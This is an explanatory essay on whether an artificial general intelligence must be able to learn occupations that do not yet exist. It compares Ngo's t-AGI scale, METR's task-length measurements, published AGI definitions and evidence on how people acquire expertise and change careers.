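# Must AGI be able to learn occupations that do not yet exist?

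## What does it mean to say that AGI must be able to learn new occupations?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for an AI system with roughly the breadth of human ability. Researchers and companies disagree about how to define it, including what it must be able to learn. Suppose a system could do every job that people do today but could not learn the new jobs that appear twenty years from now. Some writers would call it an AGI, but others would not, because people can move into kinds of work that did not exist when they went to school.

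In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, set out a scale of AI ability. He wrote that a system at the top of the scale, able to beat experts who have a year to work, would beat them at "basically everything". A commenter objected that this seemed wrong, because people take longer than a year to learn a profession, and a system that could not learn future professions would still leave people with work to do.

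### Ngo's scale

Ngo proposed the scale because he thought it was becoming less appropriate to treat AGI as a single threshold. In his terms, a *t-AGI* is a system that outperforms the majority of experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert gets time *t* per task. For example, a one-second AGI would have to beat people at recognising the objects in a picture, a one-minute AGI at looking up facts, and a one-hour AGI at sitting exams. A one-day AGI would have to be better at reviewing scientific papers, and a one-month AGI at writing a large piece of software such as a new operating system. Ngo gave no specific examples for one year, saying only that the system would have to beat people at basically everything.

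The time limit *t* applies only to the human. Ngo left open how long the AI system runs and how many copies of it work at once, and in the comments he said the framework compares what AIs can do in any amount of time with what humans can do in a bounded amount. If a program took a week to produce a better legal opinion than a lawyer can write in an hour, the opinion would still count in the program's favour at the one-hour step. Ngo did not expect this to matter much, because he thought the hard part was being able to do a task at all, and that a system which could do it would almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power.

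Ngo chose time as the measure because he regarded staying coherent over long periods as very difficult, for people as well as machines. The longer a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) works on something, the further it gets from the situations in its training data. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and calendar time, so developers can gather less data from it.

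Ngo compares AI with human experts because laypeople have so little experience of most tasks that beating "most humans" at chess or programming is not a well-defined achievement. But the scale leaves out the time experts spent training. Reading a scan counts as a one-minute task if a radiologist can do it in a minute, even though becoming a radiologist took years.

The word "most" also allows a system to reach a given step while failing at many tasks, provided they are a minority. Another reader in the thread pointed out that it is unclear what counts as a cognitive task. The scale looks rather different if "become a good mathematician" counts as one than if only "prove this lemma" does.

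### The objection

Some human projects take much longer than a year. Ngo's example was the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took Andrew Wiles about seven years. He argued that such projects "can almost always be decomposed into subtasks" that a worker can carry out without the full picture, though he granted that the full picture often helps people. If he is right, little remains to be measured above the one-year step.

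The reader who objected wrote that gaining expertise in a field is itself a task that takes people more than a year, such as learning higher mathematics from scratch, learning to code very well or becoming a surgeon. The reader argued that an AI system that can do any current profession, but cannot learn professions that do not yet exist, is "not yet human-complete", because new types of profession will arise and people will still be relevant in them. The reader guessed that a lack of training data would keep the system from learning these new professions.

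*Human-complete* has no established technical meaning. It resembles "AI-complete", an older informal label for problems that seem to require general intelligence, but it describes a system instead of a problem. On the most natural reading, a system is human-complete if it leaves no work, present or future, that still needs people because of what they can learn. A system could meet this definition even if people kept some work because customers preferred a human being or the law required one, since that would not show that the system lacked any ability.

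The claim about expertise and the claim about future professions can come apart. The claim about expertise is a complaint that the scale stops too early. A one-year AGI has to beat people who have had one year, and after one year a person who started from nothing is still a weak mathematician. Taken literally, a system could pass the one-year step on the task "learn higher mathematics" by being a slightly better first-year student. (Surgery is a less tidy example, since Ngo confined the scale to cognitive tasks and much of a surgeon's skill is in the hands.)

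For existing professions, though, this complaint may matter little in practice. Developers train AI systems on the textbooks, papers and code that a profession has produced, so a system can start with much of the knowledge that a person spends years acquiring. If a system already knew mathematics after training, nobody would much mind that it could not learn mathematics from scratch.

That shortcut isn't available for future professions. An occupation that does not exist yet has no textbooks or case records to train on, and no experts to compare the machine with, as Ngo's comparison requires. The first people to enter the occupation will be beginners too, so the test is whether they or the machine become good at it sooner. This makes the claim about future professions the more serious objection, but it also rests on more assumptions: that new professions will keep appearing in significant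 numbers, that people will fill them, and that a shortage of data would stop a capable machine from learning.

Ngo's list includes learning at three time scales: learning the rules of a new game in one hour, becoming proficient at a new game or piece of software in one day, and "becoming proficient in new fields" in one month. On his account, a one-month AGI would already have to outdo a person given a month to learn an unfamiliar field, which is a good part of what the objector asks for. The remaining dispute is over how a learner gets from proficiency after a month to expertise after ten years. This may take only more of the same learning, in which case a system that can do one month's learning can keep going month after month. Or expertise may require something that builds up over ten years and that a series of separate months would not supply. Ngo does not appear to have replied to the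 comment in the thread, although he debated a related doubt with another reader, Steven Byrnes.

### Task time and learning time

*Task time* is how long a trained person needs to do a piece of work, and *learning time* is how long that person needed to become able to do it. An operation that takes a surgeon two hours may have a learning time of ten years. The two hours fall between the one-hour and one-day steps on Ngo's scale, while the ten years, if they count as a task at all, lie far beyond the top.

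The best-known measurements of AI progress are based on how long tasks take people. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, publishes estimates of the length of task that various systems can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and credited Ngo with the idea of measuring tasks by human time. They timed skilled people on software and research tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to find the task length, in human hours as on Ngo's scale, at which each agent succeeds half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns against reading this figure as the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

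The people METR timed had about five years of relevant experience on average. The measured task lengths don't include that learning time, but they are affected by it, because how long a task takes depends on what the worker already knows. Kwa and colleagues saw this on a small set of repairs to METR's own code, where outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, who already knew the code. The AI agents' results were in line with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted.

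METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as something a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours with little or no background knowledge of the project. This is one reason it gives why an eight-hour result would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. In eight hours of work, an experienced employee draws on a good deal of earlier learning that a newcomer lacks.

At the scale of a month, the two quantities begin to overlap. Kwa and colleagues read Ngo's month as 167 working hours, and that length interested them because it is roughly when new employees begin to complete their onboarding and produce value. They suggested that a system that could handle month-long tasks might be able to pick up the background to a job as an employee does. That would be learning on the job, but it would fall far short of learning a profession, since a decade of full-time training at 167 hours a month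 comes to about 20,000 hours.

Measurement has not kept up with this part of the scale. In May 2026, METR added a notice that its results above 16 hours, about a tenth of a working month, were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

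Tasks and occupations also differ in kind. A task is one piece of work with a result. METR uses the word for a coherent unit that can't be trivially split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task. An occupation is a changing bundle of tasks held together by shared expertise. Surgeons operate, but they also decide whether to operate, talk to patients and train their juniors, and the mix shifts as techniques change. A machine might do every task surgeons do today and still lack a surgeon's ability to learn a technique that appears next year.

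### Where an AI system could keep what it learns

A person who learns something at work on Monday usually still knows it on Tuesday. Whether a current AI system retains what it learns depends on which part of the system one means. A language model's knowledge from training is in its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. While it works, the model also reads a *context*, text containing its instructions, any documents it needs and the work so far. The model usually runs within a *harness*, software that gives it tools, stores notes and puts relevant notes back into the context later. A *frozen model* is one whose weights do not change while it is in use.

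AI agents generally run on models whose weights stay fixed between updates. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) describe an agent that resolves a difficult customer request today and has to work it out again when the same request arrives tomorrow. Developers could update the weights more often, but each update needs training equipment and new safety checks, and it may damage abilities the model already had. The three researchers work for a company that builds external memory for agents, so they have an interest in stressing the problem, but their account of how these systems work does not depend on that interest.

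A single formula covers the possibilities. The CLE Team (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, a test of whether agents improve with experience in professional work, wrote one step of learning as

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

θ stands for the weights, *s* for what the harness has stored, *e* for the experience available at that step, and *U* for the procedure that turns experience into changes. In a frozen model θ stays the same, so the step produces (θₙ, sₙ₊₁). Anything the system retains from its work must then be stored in the harness, and the model gets it back by reading it.

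The 2023 comment does not specify which of these parts would have to do the learning. A frozen model can work out something new in its context, its harness can record it, and the developer can later train a new model on the results. People who agree that an AGI must be able to learn new occupations may disagree about whether all of these count as learning.

Someone who thinks a one-year AGI would be general enough has two main answers to the objection. One is *decomposition*, the idea that learning a profession, like proving a theorem, splits into shorter pieces, and that a system that can do the pieces can do the whole. The other is *generalisation*, or doing well on tasks unlike those in training. A system that generalised broadly enough could do a new job well from the start, without the long apprenticeship that people go through.

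## Do published definitions of AGI require learning?

Some definitions of AGI describe what a system must be able to do, some describe what it must be able to learn, and some require both. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort the definitions in use in a similar way, by whether they describe an AI that can learn tasks or one that can do them out of the box. They also sort them by the range of tasks covered: anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or only the important things people can do.

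To compare the definitions, suppose a frozen model beats people at every job that exists today. It can read whatever a task provides, but it keeps nothing afterwards, either in its weights or in notes. This is close to the system the 2023 commenter had in mind.

### Doing the jobs that exist

OpenAI's charter, its 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). The frozen model would meet this definition, since it outperforms people at all of today's work and the definition requires only most of it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) adopted a similar definition in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, and said it emphasises measurable performance on tasks.

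How long the model would keep passing depends on what "economically valuable work" means. If it means the work people did when OpenAI wrote the charter, a model that passes once will always pass. If it means whatever work has value at the time of the test, the model can stop being an AGI because the economy has changed.

The word "most" would delay this. Suppose the model outperforms people at a share *p* of today's work, measured by value. New kinds of work that it cannot do then grow to a share *n* of the economy, and all the older kinds shrink in proportion. The model still meets the charter's condition as long as

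p(1 − n) > 1/2

If the model can do everything today, *p* is 1, and it stops counting as an AGI only when new work reaches half of the economy. If *p* is 0.9, the threshold is about 44%. So even on the stricter reading, new work could make up two fifths of the economy, and a model that could do none of it would still count as an AGI.

Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, set a harder standard in a 2005 article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* He wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs would have to be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and researchers could track progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines did acceptably. The Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces the sample of job titles he took from an American job bank.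 The sample includes paralegal, geographer and computer programmer, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide. Nilsson's test therefore covers manual work, which Ngo's scale leaves out.

*What is AGI?* (2013), an explainer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that Nilsson amended the test later in his article so that people would only need the capability to automate the jobs, even if machines had not yet taken them over. He did this partly because many of today's jobs would probably disappear, as making buggy whips did. The amendment accounts for jobs that disappear before a machine does them, but not for jobs that appear afterwards, so the frozen model would still pass.

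MIRI suggested making the test concrete with an agreed list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. A fixed list would exclude any job invented after it was drawn up, so a frozen model could pass without being able to learn new jobs.

Holding a job usually involves learning. Programmers have to pick up new tools, and paralegals have to get to know their firm's clients and how its lawyers like things done. The frozen model could look some of this up each time, but not what nobody has written down. If performing a job means holding it for ten years, a model that keeps nothing from its work may be unable to perform every present job. The commenter's example would then be partly impossible, because staying good at old work takes some of the same ability as learning new work. If performing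 a job means doing today's tasks to today's standard, the example makes sense and the model passes. Neither the charter's wording nor Nilsson's specifies which is meant, but an examiner who wants a result within the year will have to use the second meaning.

### Older definitions that asked for learning

Nilsson's test measures performance, but he thought a machine should come to pass it by learning. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes the summary of his article, where he argued for "general-purpose, educable systems" that can learn, and be taught, any of the thousands of jobs that humans can perform, rather than a separate machine for each job. Such a system would begin with a minimal but still extensive set of abilities, including the ability to improve through learning. He was presumably thinking of existing jobs,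 but a system that people could teach any of those would have a good chance of learning new ones too.

The demand for learning is therefore at least 18 years older than the 2023 comment. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives a history that takes it back further. Mark Gubrud, who first used the term AGI, in 1997, described systems that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that people can use wherever they would otherwise need a human intelligence. In their 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence*, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin wrote that AGI systems should also be able to learn, so that they could solve problems they "didn't know about at the time of their creation". This is nearly the commenter's point, though about problems rather than professions. The frozen model fails this condition, unless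 the new problems are small enough to solve in one sitting.

Adams and colleagues, who met at a 2009 workshop to draw up a roadmap for AGI research, were stricter. Their requirements included learning incrementally while the system was running, without anyone reprogramming it for new tasks. The system could change a great deal over its life, but it had to make the changes itself. They gave Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011, as an example of what to avoid. Moving Watson to insurance or call-centre support would have taken so much reprogramming that they compared it to operating on a person's brain for each new kind of task.

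Goertzel also proposed a test of learning. MIRI reports that he would accept that someone had created an AGI when a robot could enrol at a human university, take classes in the same way as the other students and get its degree. This test looked better in 2012 than it does today, because a language model may now have seen most of the syllabus in training and could get the degree without learning anything on the course. For the test to work now, the university would have to teach a subject that was new to the machine, ideally one that was new to everyone.

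### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and three colleagues, including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, propose that researchers stop aiming for AGI and aim instead for *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI). They define SAI as intelligence capable of "adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and of adapting to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly an agent acquires new skills and learns new tasks, and would leave performance on day one out of the definition. They say the closest existing definition is François Chollet's, which treats intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills.

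A frozen model does not count as AGI under a definition that requires learning, however good it is at today's jobs, but a system that could do no job when first switched on might.

Goldfeder and colleagues first argue that people are not general. They say evolution made humans good at what they needed to survive, and that people adapt well only within that range. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history. It is not particularly hard to write a program that plays far better than Carlsen, so in their view he is good at chess only compared with other people. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have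 limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems.

That may be right, but it does not much affect the question about occupations. Any occupation that people might hold in twenty years will be one that people can learn. A machine that could learn everything people can learn would satisfy the 2023 commenter, whether or not that range is wide enough to be called "general".

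Goldfeder and colleagues also question whether a fully general system is feasible. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem in machine learning, which states that no single learning algorithm works best for every problem. They add that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over an unlimited number of tasks has almost nothing left for each. These arguments count against a machine that can do anything, but they are weaker against one that can do human jobs. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, and human jobs share a good deal of it, including language, arithmetic and dealing with other people.

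Their more relevant objection is that the charter's definition cannot be assessed, because an evaluator would have to test an ever-growing set of tasks. Future occupations clearly illustrate this problem, since nobody can write a test for a job that does not exist. They argue that evaluators can measure the speed of learning now.

An evaluator who measures learning speed still has to choose which tasks to time, and the result applies to future jobs only if they resemble those tasks. Speed alone also does not show how skilled a system becomes. One system might reach a beginner's level in an hour and stay there, while another takes a month and overtakes the experts. The definition of SAI covers this by requiring the system to end up better than people, but the paper leaves open how to decide which tasks have utility.

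LeCun and his colleagues expect specialised systems to do better than a single generalist, and they write that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. If they are right, engineers may respond to a new occupation by building a new specialised system for it. Their definition does not settle whether that would count as one system adapting or as engineers making another.

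### Definitions that ask for both

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. It includes learning new skills among the abilities a general system needs. The frozen model lacks this ability, but it is less clear how much that should count against it if it succeeds at everything else.

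Other definitions state both conditions. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines "full" AGI as a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts and can "acquire new skills and transfer capability to new domains". The frozen model meets the first condition, at least for the tasks in today's jobs, but fails the second. Some forecasters use a similar threshold, *top-expert-dominating AI*, which means a system at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. On the most natural reading, learning a new skill is a cognitive task, so this threshold includes it too.

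*A Definition of AGI*, published by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues in October 2025, defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". The paper scores models on ten broad, equally weighted abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model of human cognition, using tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, though OpenAI has since replaced both. The models did well on tests that drew on knowledge but had what the paper calls critical deficits in more basic abilities, particularly long-term memory storage.

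Long-term memory storage is one of the ten equally weighted abilities, so the frozen model, which would score nothing on it, could reach at most 90%. That falls short of the definition, which requires matching an educated adult, but it looks close to success. The figure is misleading about new occupations, because a worker who could retain nothing would never progress beyond the first day of any new job. This is a drawback of the equal weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues chose to give priority to breadth.

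Burnell and colleagues' framework, from March 2026, lists ten faculties without reducing them to a single average. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Burnell and colleagues define learning as the ability to "acquire new knowledge, skills, or understanding through experience, study, or instruction". This covers learning from a teacher, from books and by doing the job. Learning by doing the job matters most for a new occupation, which at first has no teachers or books.

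To apply the framework, evaluators would give the same unseen tasks to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. Under the framework, a system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and is likely to struggle in at least some real situations. A high score in reasoning would therefore not make up for a low score in learning.

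Still, the frozen model might do well on such a test. The volunteers have to do the same tasks under the same conditions, and few of them will spend more than a few hours or days on it. Tests of learning will therefore tend to be short, such as picking up an artificial language in an afternoon, which the model could do by reading its context. They couldn't cover the ten years it takes to become a surgeon. Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, and they care about what it accomplishes, not how. If the frozen model came with a harness that took notes, the notes would count. They listed learning among the areas where existing benchmarks had large gaps, so there were few ways to test it when the framework appeared.

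### OpenAI's statement in September 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. According to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at a briefing that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports a more guarded version, that it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. Brockman connected this with Astra's ability to operate a computer as a person does, and said AGI had come in bits and pieces instead of in one big moment.

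Brockman offered no definition that would settle the matter. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report from the technology site The New Stack in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

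Astra's demonstrations included formatting a legal contract, laying out a circuit board and drafting a tax return. These are the right kind of evidence for the charter's definition. They do not show that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work, a good deal of which does not happen on a computer, but enough evidence of the same kind could. Astra fails Nilsson's test because a model that works through software cannot do the job of a dishwasher or a roofer's helper.

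A longer list of finished tasks would not satisfy a definition that requires learning, because none of them shows whether Astra gets better at a job the longer it does it. A more relevant result from OpenAI is Astra's score of over 98% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that Forlini describes as a test of reasoning in situations a model has not met before. That is good evidence that Astra can handle unfamiliar situations, although the benchmark's puzzles are much smaller than an occupation.

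Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also declared that AGI had arrived. According to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that Huang had given no evidence or definition. Marcus also said there that Astra met only one or two of the ten points in Marcus's own definition. Brockman and Marcus could agree on everything Astra had done and still disagree about whether it was an AGI.

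### Is this only a choice of words?

People can use "AGI" for a system that does present jobs or for one that also learns new ones without making a factual mistake, so the dispute may look like a matter of convention. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the word gives a false impression of agreement and that each definition carries values with it. The charter's definition, for example, puts economic value first, which they consider contentious. They also distinguish among many senses of "generality" in machine learning, including the capacity to be trained for any task and the ability to perform many predefined ones. They would prefer researchers to name specific goals and to stop using AGI as the field's overall aim.

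In reply to a similar objection, Goldfeder and colleagues argue that words matter a great deal when they define a field's goal, because a bad definition can misdirect research. That is a reason to choose the word carefully, but it does not show that the choice is more than a convention.

Although the label AGI is a convention, whether a system can learn new work is a fact about it, and that fact helps to predict what people will be needed for. Suppose two systems do every present job equally well, but only one can learn new work. If new occupations that need learning have appeared twenty years later, people will still be needed in them in a world that has only the system that can't learn. In a world that has the other system, people may not be needed for anything they can learn.

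The prediction holds only if the frozen system cannot already do the new occupations. Pacific Standard's *The Future of Work* argues that automation will create more jobs, but that machines will be able to do many of them as well. If most new work is old work in a new combination, the frozen system could do it at once, and its inability to learn would matter little. A developer might also train a replacement every time a new occupation appeared. People might then be needed only until each replacement was ready.

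An AGI's ability to learn does not predict whether people will have jobs. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *what will remain for people to do* describes work that people might keep even with AGI, because customers prefer a human or the task calls for a person's moral judgement.

Sarma and colleagues found that differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement over when AGI will arrive, and that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. A shared definition would therefore not end the arguments about AGI. But it would help if anyone who announced an AGI also said whether the system could learn a job that did not exist when its makers trained it. The table below applies each definition to the example of the frozen model without notes.

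| Definition | What the system must do | Would the frozen model pass? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Yes, at least until new work outweighs old |
| Nilsson's employment test | Be capable of the jobs people do | Yes, if the jobs themselves stay the same |
| Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 book | Solve varied problems, and learn to solve ones unknown when it was made | No, except for small problems |
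| Adams and colleagues | Take on new tasks without reprogramming, and learn while running | No |
| SAI | Adapt until it exceeds people at any human task, and adapt to useful non-human ones | No |
| *Levels of AGI* | Perform well over a wide range of tasks, including learning new skills | Not on learning |
| "Full" AGI | Match top experts at essentially all cognitive tasks, and acquire new skills | No |
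| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult in ten abilities | No, but it could score up to 90% |
| Burnell and colleagues | Match people in ten faculties, including learning | Possibly, if the tests of learning are short |

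## How do people learn occupations, and which people set the standard?

Most definitions of AGI that require learning use people as the standard. But people differ greatly in how long they take to learn an occupation and in which occupations they could learn at all, so how hard the requirement is to meet depends on which people it refers to.

### How long expertise takes

The training needed to enter an occupation ranges from days to years. Among American licences with a set training time, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found a median in 2023 of 15 days for nursing assistants, a year for licensed practical nurses and three years for plumbers. The Bureau also reported that 53.7% of American civilian workers in 2022 had jobs that required over a year of preparation, including education. Its *Occupational Requirements in the United States* (2024) puts only 1.7% of workers in jobs that need just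 a demonstration of up to four hours.

These figures are minimums for holding a job, and expertise takes longer. *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) argued that reaching an international level in most fields takes at least ten years of *deliberate practice*, meaning activities designed specifically to improve performance. Thirty violin students at a West Berlin music academy estimated how much they had practised alone in each year since taking up the instrument. By these estimates, the best students had practised for an average total of 7,410 hours by the age of 18, the good ones 5,301 and the future music teachers 3,420. Ten professionals from leading Berlin orchestras recalled almost the same amount as the best students.

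Ericsson and his co-authors did not count ordinary work as deliberate practice. People at work have to perform reliably, so they tend to stay with methods they know. A baseball batter may get 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour game, but several hundred in a practice session of the same length.

Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the violin study with 39 students in Cleveland, using interviewers who did not know which group each student belonged to. This time the good violinists had practised more by age 18 than the best ones (9,844 hours against 8,224), although the difference was not statistically significant. The less accomplished violinists had practised only 4,558 hours. The overall effect was substantial, but about half as large as in the original study.

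*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara et al., 2014) had already combined 88 studies with a total of 11,135 participants to estimate how much of the variation in performance is associated with practice. A *Corrigendum* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2018) corrected the paper, and *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) gives the revised figures.

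| Field | Variance explained by practice, 2014 | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | Less than 1% | 1% |
| All fields | 12% | 14% |

The figure for professions is the most relevant to occupations, but also the least well supported, because it came from only seven results covering 321 people. Ericsson rejected 87 of the 88 studies, saying they did not measure deliberate practice as he defined it. Hambrick and colleagues replied that he had earlier cited several of the same studies as evidence for his view.

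A low percentage does not mean people can do a job without training. The percentages describe differences between people, and everyone in a group may improve enormously with practice but still differ for other reasons. Hambrick and colleagues consider it uncontroversial that expertise requires training. They cite a student who went from remembering 7 random digits to remembering 79 after more than 200 hours of practice.

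The studies show that there is no single human learning time for a machine to match. In a sample of chess players from Buenos Aires, the practice needed to become a master ranged from 3,016 to 23,608 hours. A machine that took 10,000 hours would have been faster than some of these masters and slower than others.

Fast early progress also does not reliably identify the people who eventually go furthest. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed evidence on 34,839 top adult performers in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, and found that the world's top ten chess players under 14 and the later adult top ten were nearly 90% different people. World-class performers had typically progressed more slowly at first than those just below them, and had practised a wider range of disciplines. Selection may account for part of this, since a slow starter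 who still reaches the top probably has other advantages. Among young and less elite performers, early results and specialised practice do predict later success. Even so, the finding is a reason for caution about predicting how good a machine would eventually become from a test of its learning over an afternoon.

All this evidence comes from established fields, where beginners have teachers and known methods of practice. Ericsson and colleagues note that such methods developed gradually as standards rose. When competitive typing was young, the winning speed at the world championship rose from 82 words per minute in 1904 to 147 in 1923. It may therefore be fairly easy for a machine to match the first people in a new occupation, but much harder to match their successors.

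### Adults who change occupation

The violinists started at about age eight, whereas many people who enter a new occupation will be adults leaving an old one. The best evidence on whether training helps adults change occupations comes from randomised trials, which compare people offered a place on a programme with similar people who were not.

*Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviews trials of American programmes that train low-wage workers for jobs in a particular industry. The programmes raised earnings by 12 to 34% after training, and the gains lasted. For one programme, WorkAdvance, the researchers traced the gains to participants getting jobs in better-paid industries and occupations. The research organisation MDRC reports that the WorkAdvance study enrolled 2,564 people across four training providers, and that earnings rose for some of the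 programmes in some of the first three years.

So adults can change occupation, and training can help them do it. However, the programmes screened applicants and gave participants support besides training, so the results do not show that any low-wage worker could do the same. Earnings are also an indirect measure of learning, because a programme can raise them by helping people find better employers.

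Without such help, most people seem to move into work closer to their old jobs. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, followed former call centre workers in middle-income countries. Of those who changed jobs, 10.8% went into technical support, customer success (helping clients get value from a product), or software and data, where median pay was 7 to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

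These figures show where people went, which may be quite different from what they could have learned. Some call centre workers might make good programmers but lack the money to retrain or an employer willing to hire them. A standard for machines based on what displaced workers actually do would be considerably lower than one based on what they could do with good training.

### Typical person, best person or whole species

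There are at least three ways to turn "people can learn new occupations" into a standard for machines. Let L(*p*) be the set of occupations that person *p* could learn to do competently with suitable training.

On a *typical-person standard*, a system has to be able to learn whatever an ordinary adult could learn. On a *best-person standard*, it has to match L(p) for the single most versatile learner. On a *whole-species standard*, it has to be able to learn every occupation that at least one person could learn:

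L(p₁) ∪ L(p₂) ∪ L(p₃) ∪ …

The last set is larger than any one person's. Nobody has the aptitude or the time to learn every occupation. A forty-year career has room for only four occupations that take ten years each. Goldfeder, LeCun and their co-authors similarly argue that people are specialists. A society covers a wide range of work because different people learn different parts of it.

The 2023 commenter's objection depends on the whole-species standard. Suppose a new occupation appears that only one adult in a thousand could learn. A machine could meet the typical-person standard without being able to learn this occupation, and the economy would still need those few people. Even a machine that met the best-person standard might be unable to learn it, if the work required a talent that the most versatile person lacked.

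Published definitions differ on which people set the standard. Burnell and colleagues' representative sample of adults is close to a typical-person standard, while Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence requires a system to exceed the whole-species standard. Ngo's scale uses different experts for each task, and together they cover far more tasks than any one of them could.

### The complaint that AGI definitions exclude people

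No human being meets a definition of AGI that covers everything humanity can do. In a partly fictionalised dialogue that circulated in online debates about AGI, a professor proposes that an AI is "definitely an AGI" if it can replace more than half of all the jobs that humans can currently do. He reasons that an average person can do an average number of jobs after some training. The other speaker objects that nobody, living or dead, could do more than half of all jobs. A superintelligence would therefore pass the test, but a system with the general intelligence of an ordinary person would not.

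One reader disagreed, and was fairly confident of being able to do more than half of human jobs, one at a time, after perhaps three weeks of training and with knowledge of every language. Another pointed out that it depends on whether one counts workers or distinct job titles, since a few easily learned jobs employ a great many people. The American figures are against the first reader even if one counts workers, because more than half of them need over a year of preparation. (A reader with a degree would already have done some of it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts a bachelor's degree as two years.)

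The same debate produced definitions that ordinary people could meet. One is "Barnettian AGI", named after Matthew Barnett, who wrote criteria for it on the forecasting site Metaculus. In his revised version, an AI spends at least two hours trying to convince expert judges that it is human. It passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the people taking part. This test doesn't exclude most people, but two hours of conversation cannot show whether a system could learn to be a plumber.

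Critics of demanding definitions also worry about their effect on public debate. If "human-level" means "as good as the best human at everything", people may think AGI is far off when a system with ordinary human abilities is close or already here. Others reply that much of what makes human intelligence important, such as science, depends on abilities most people lack.

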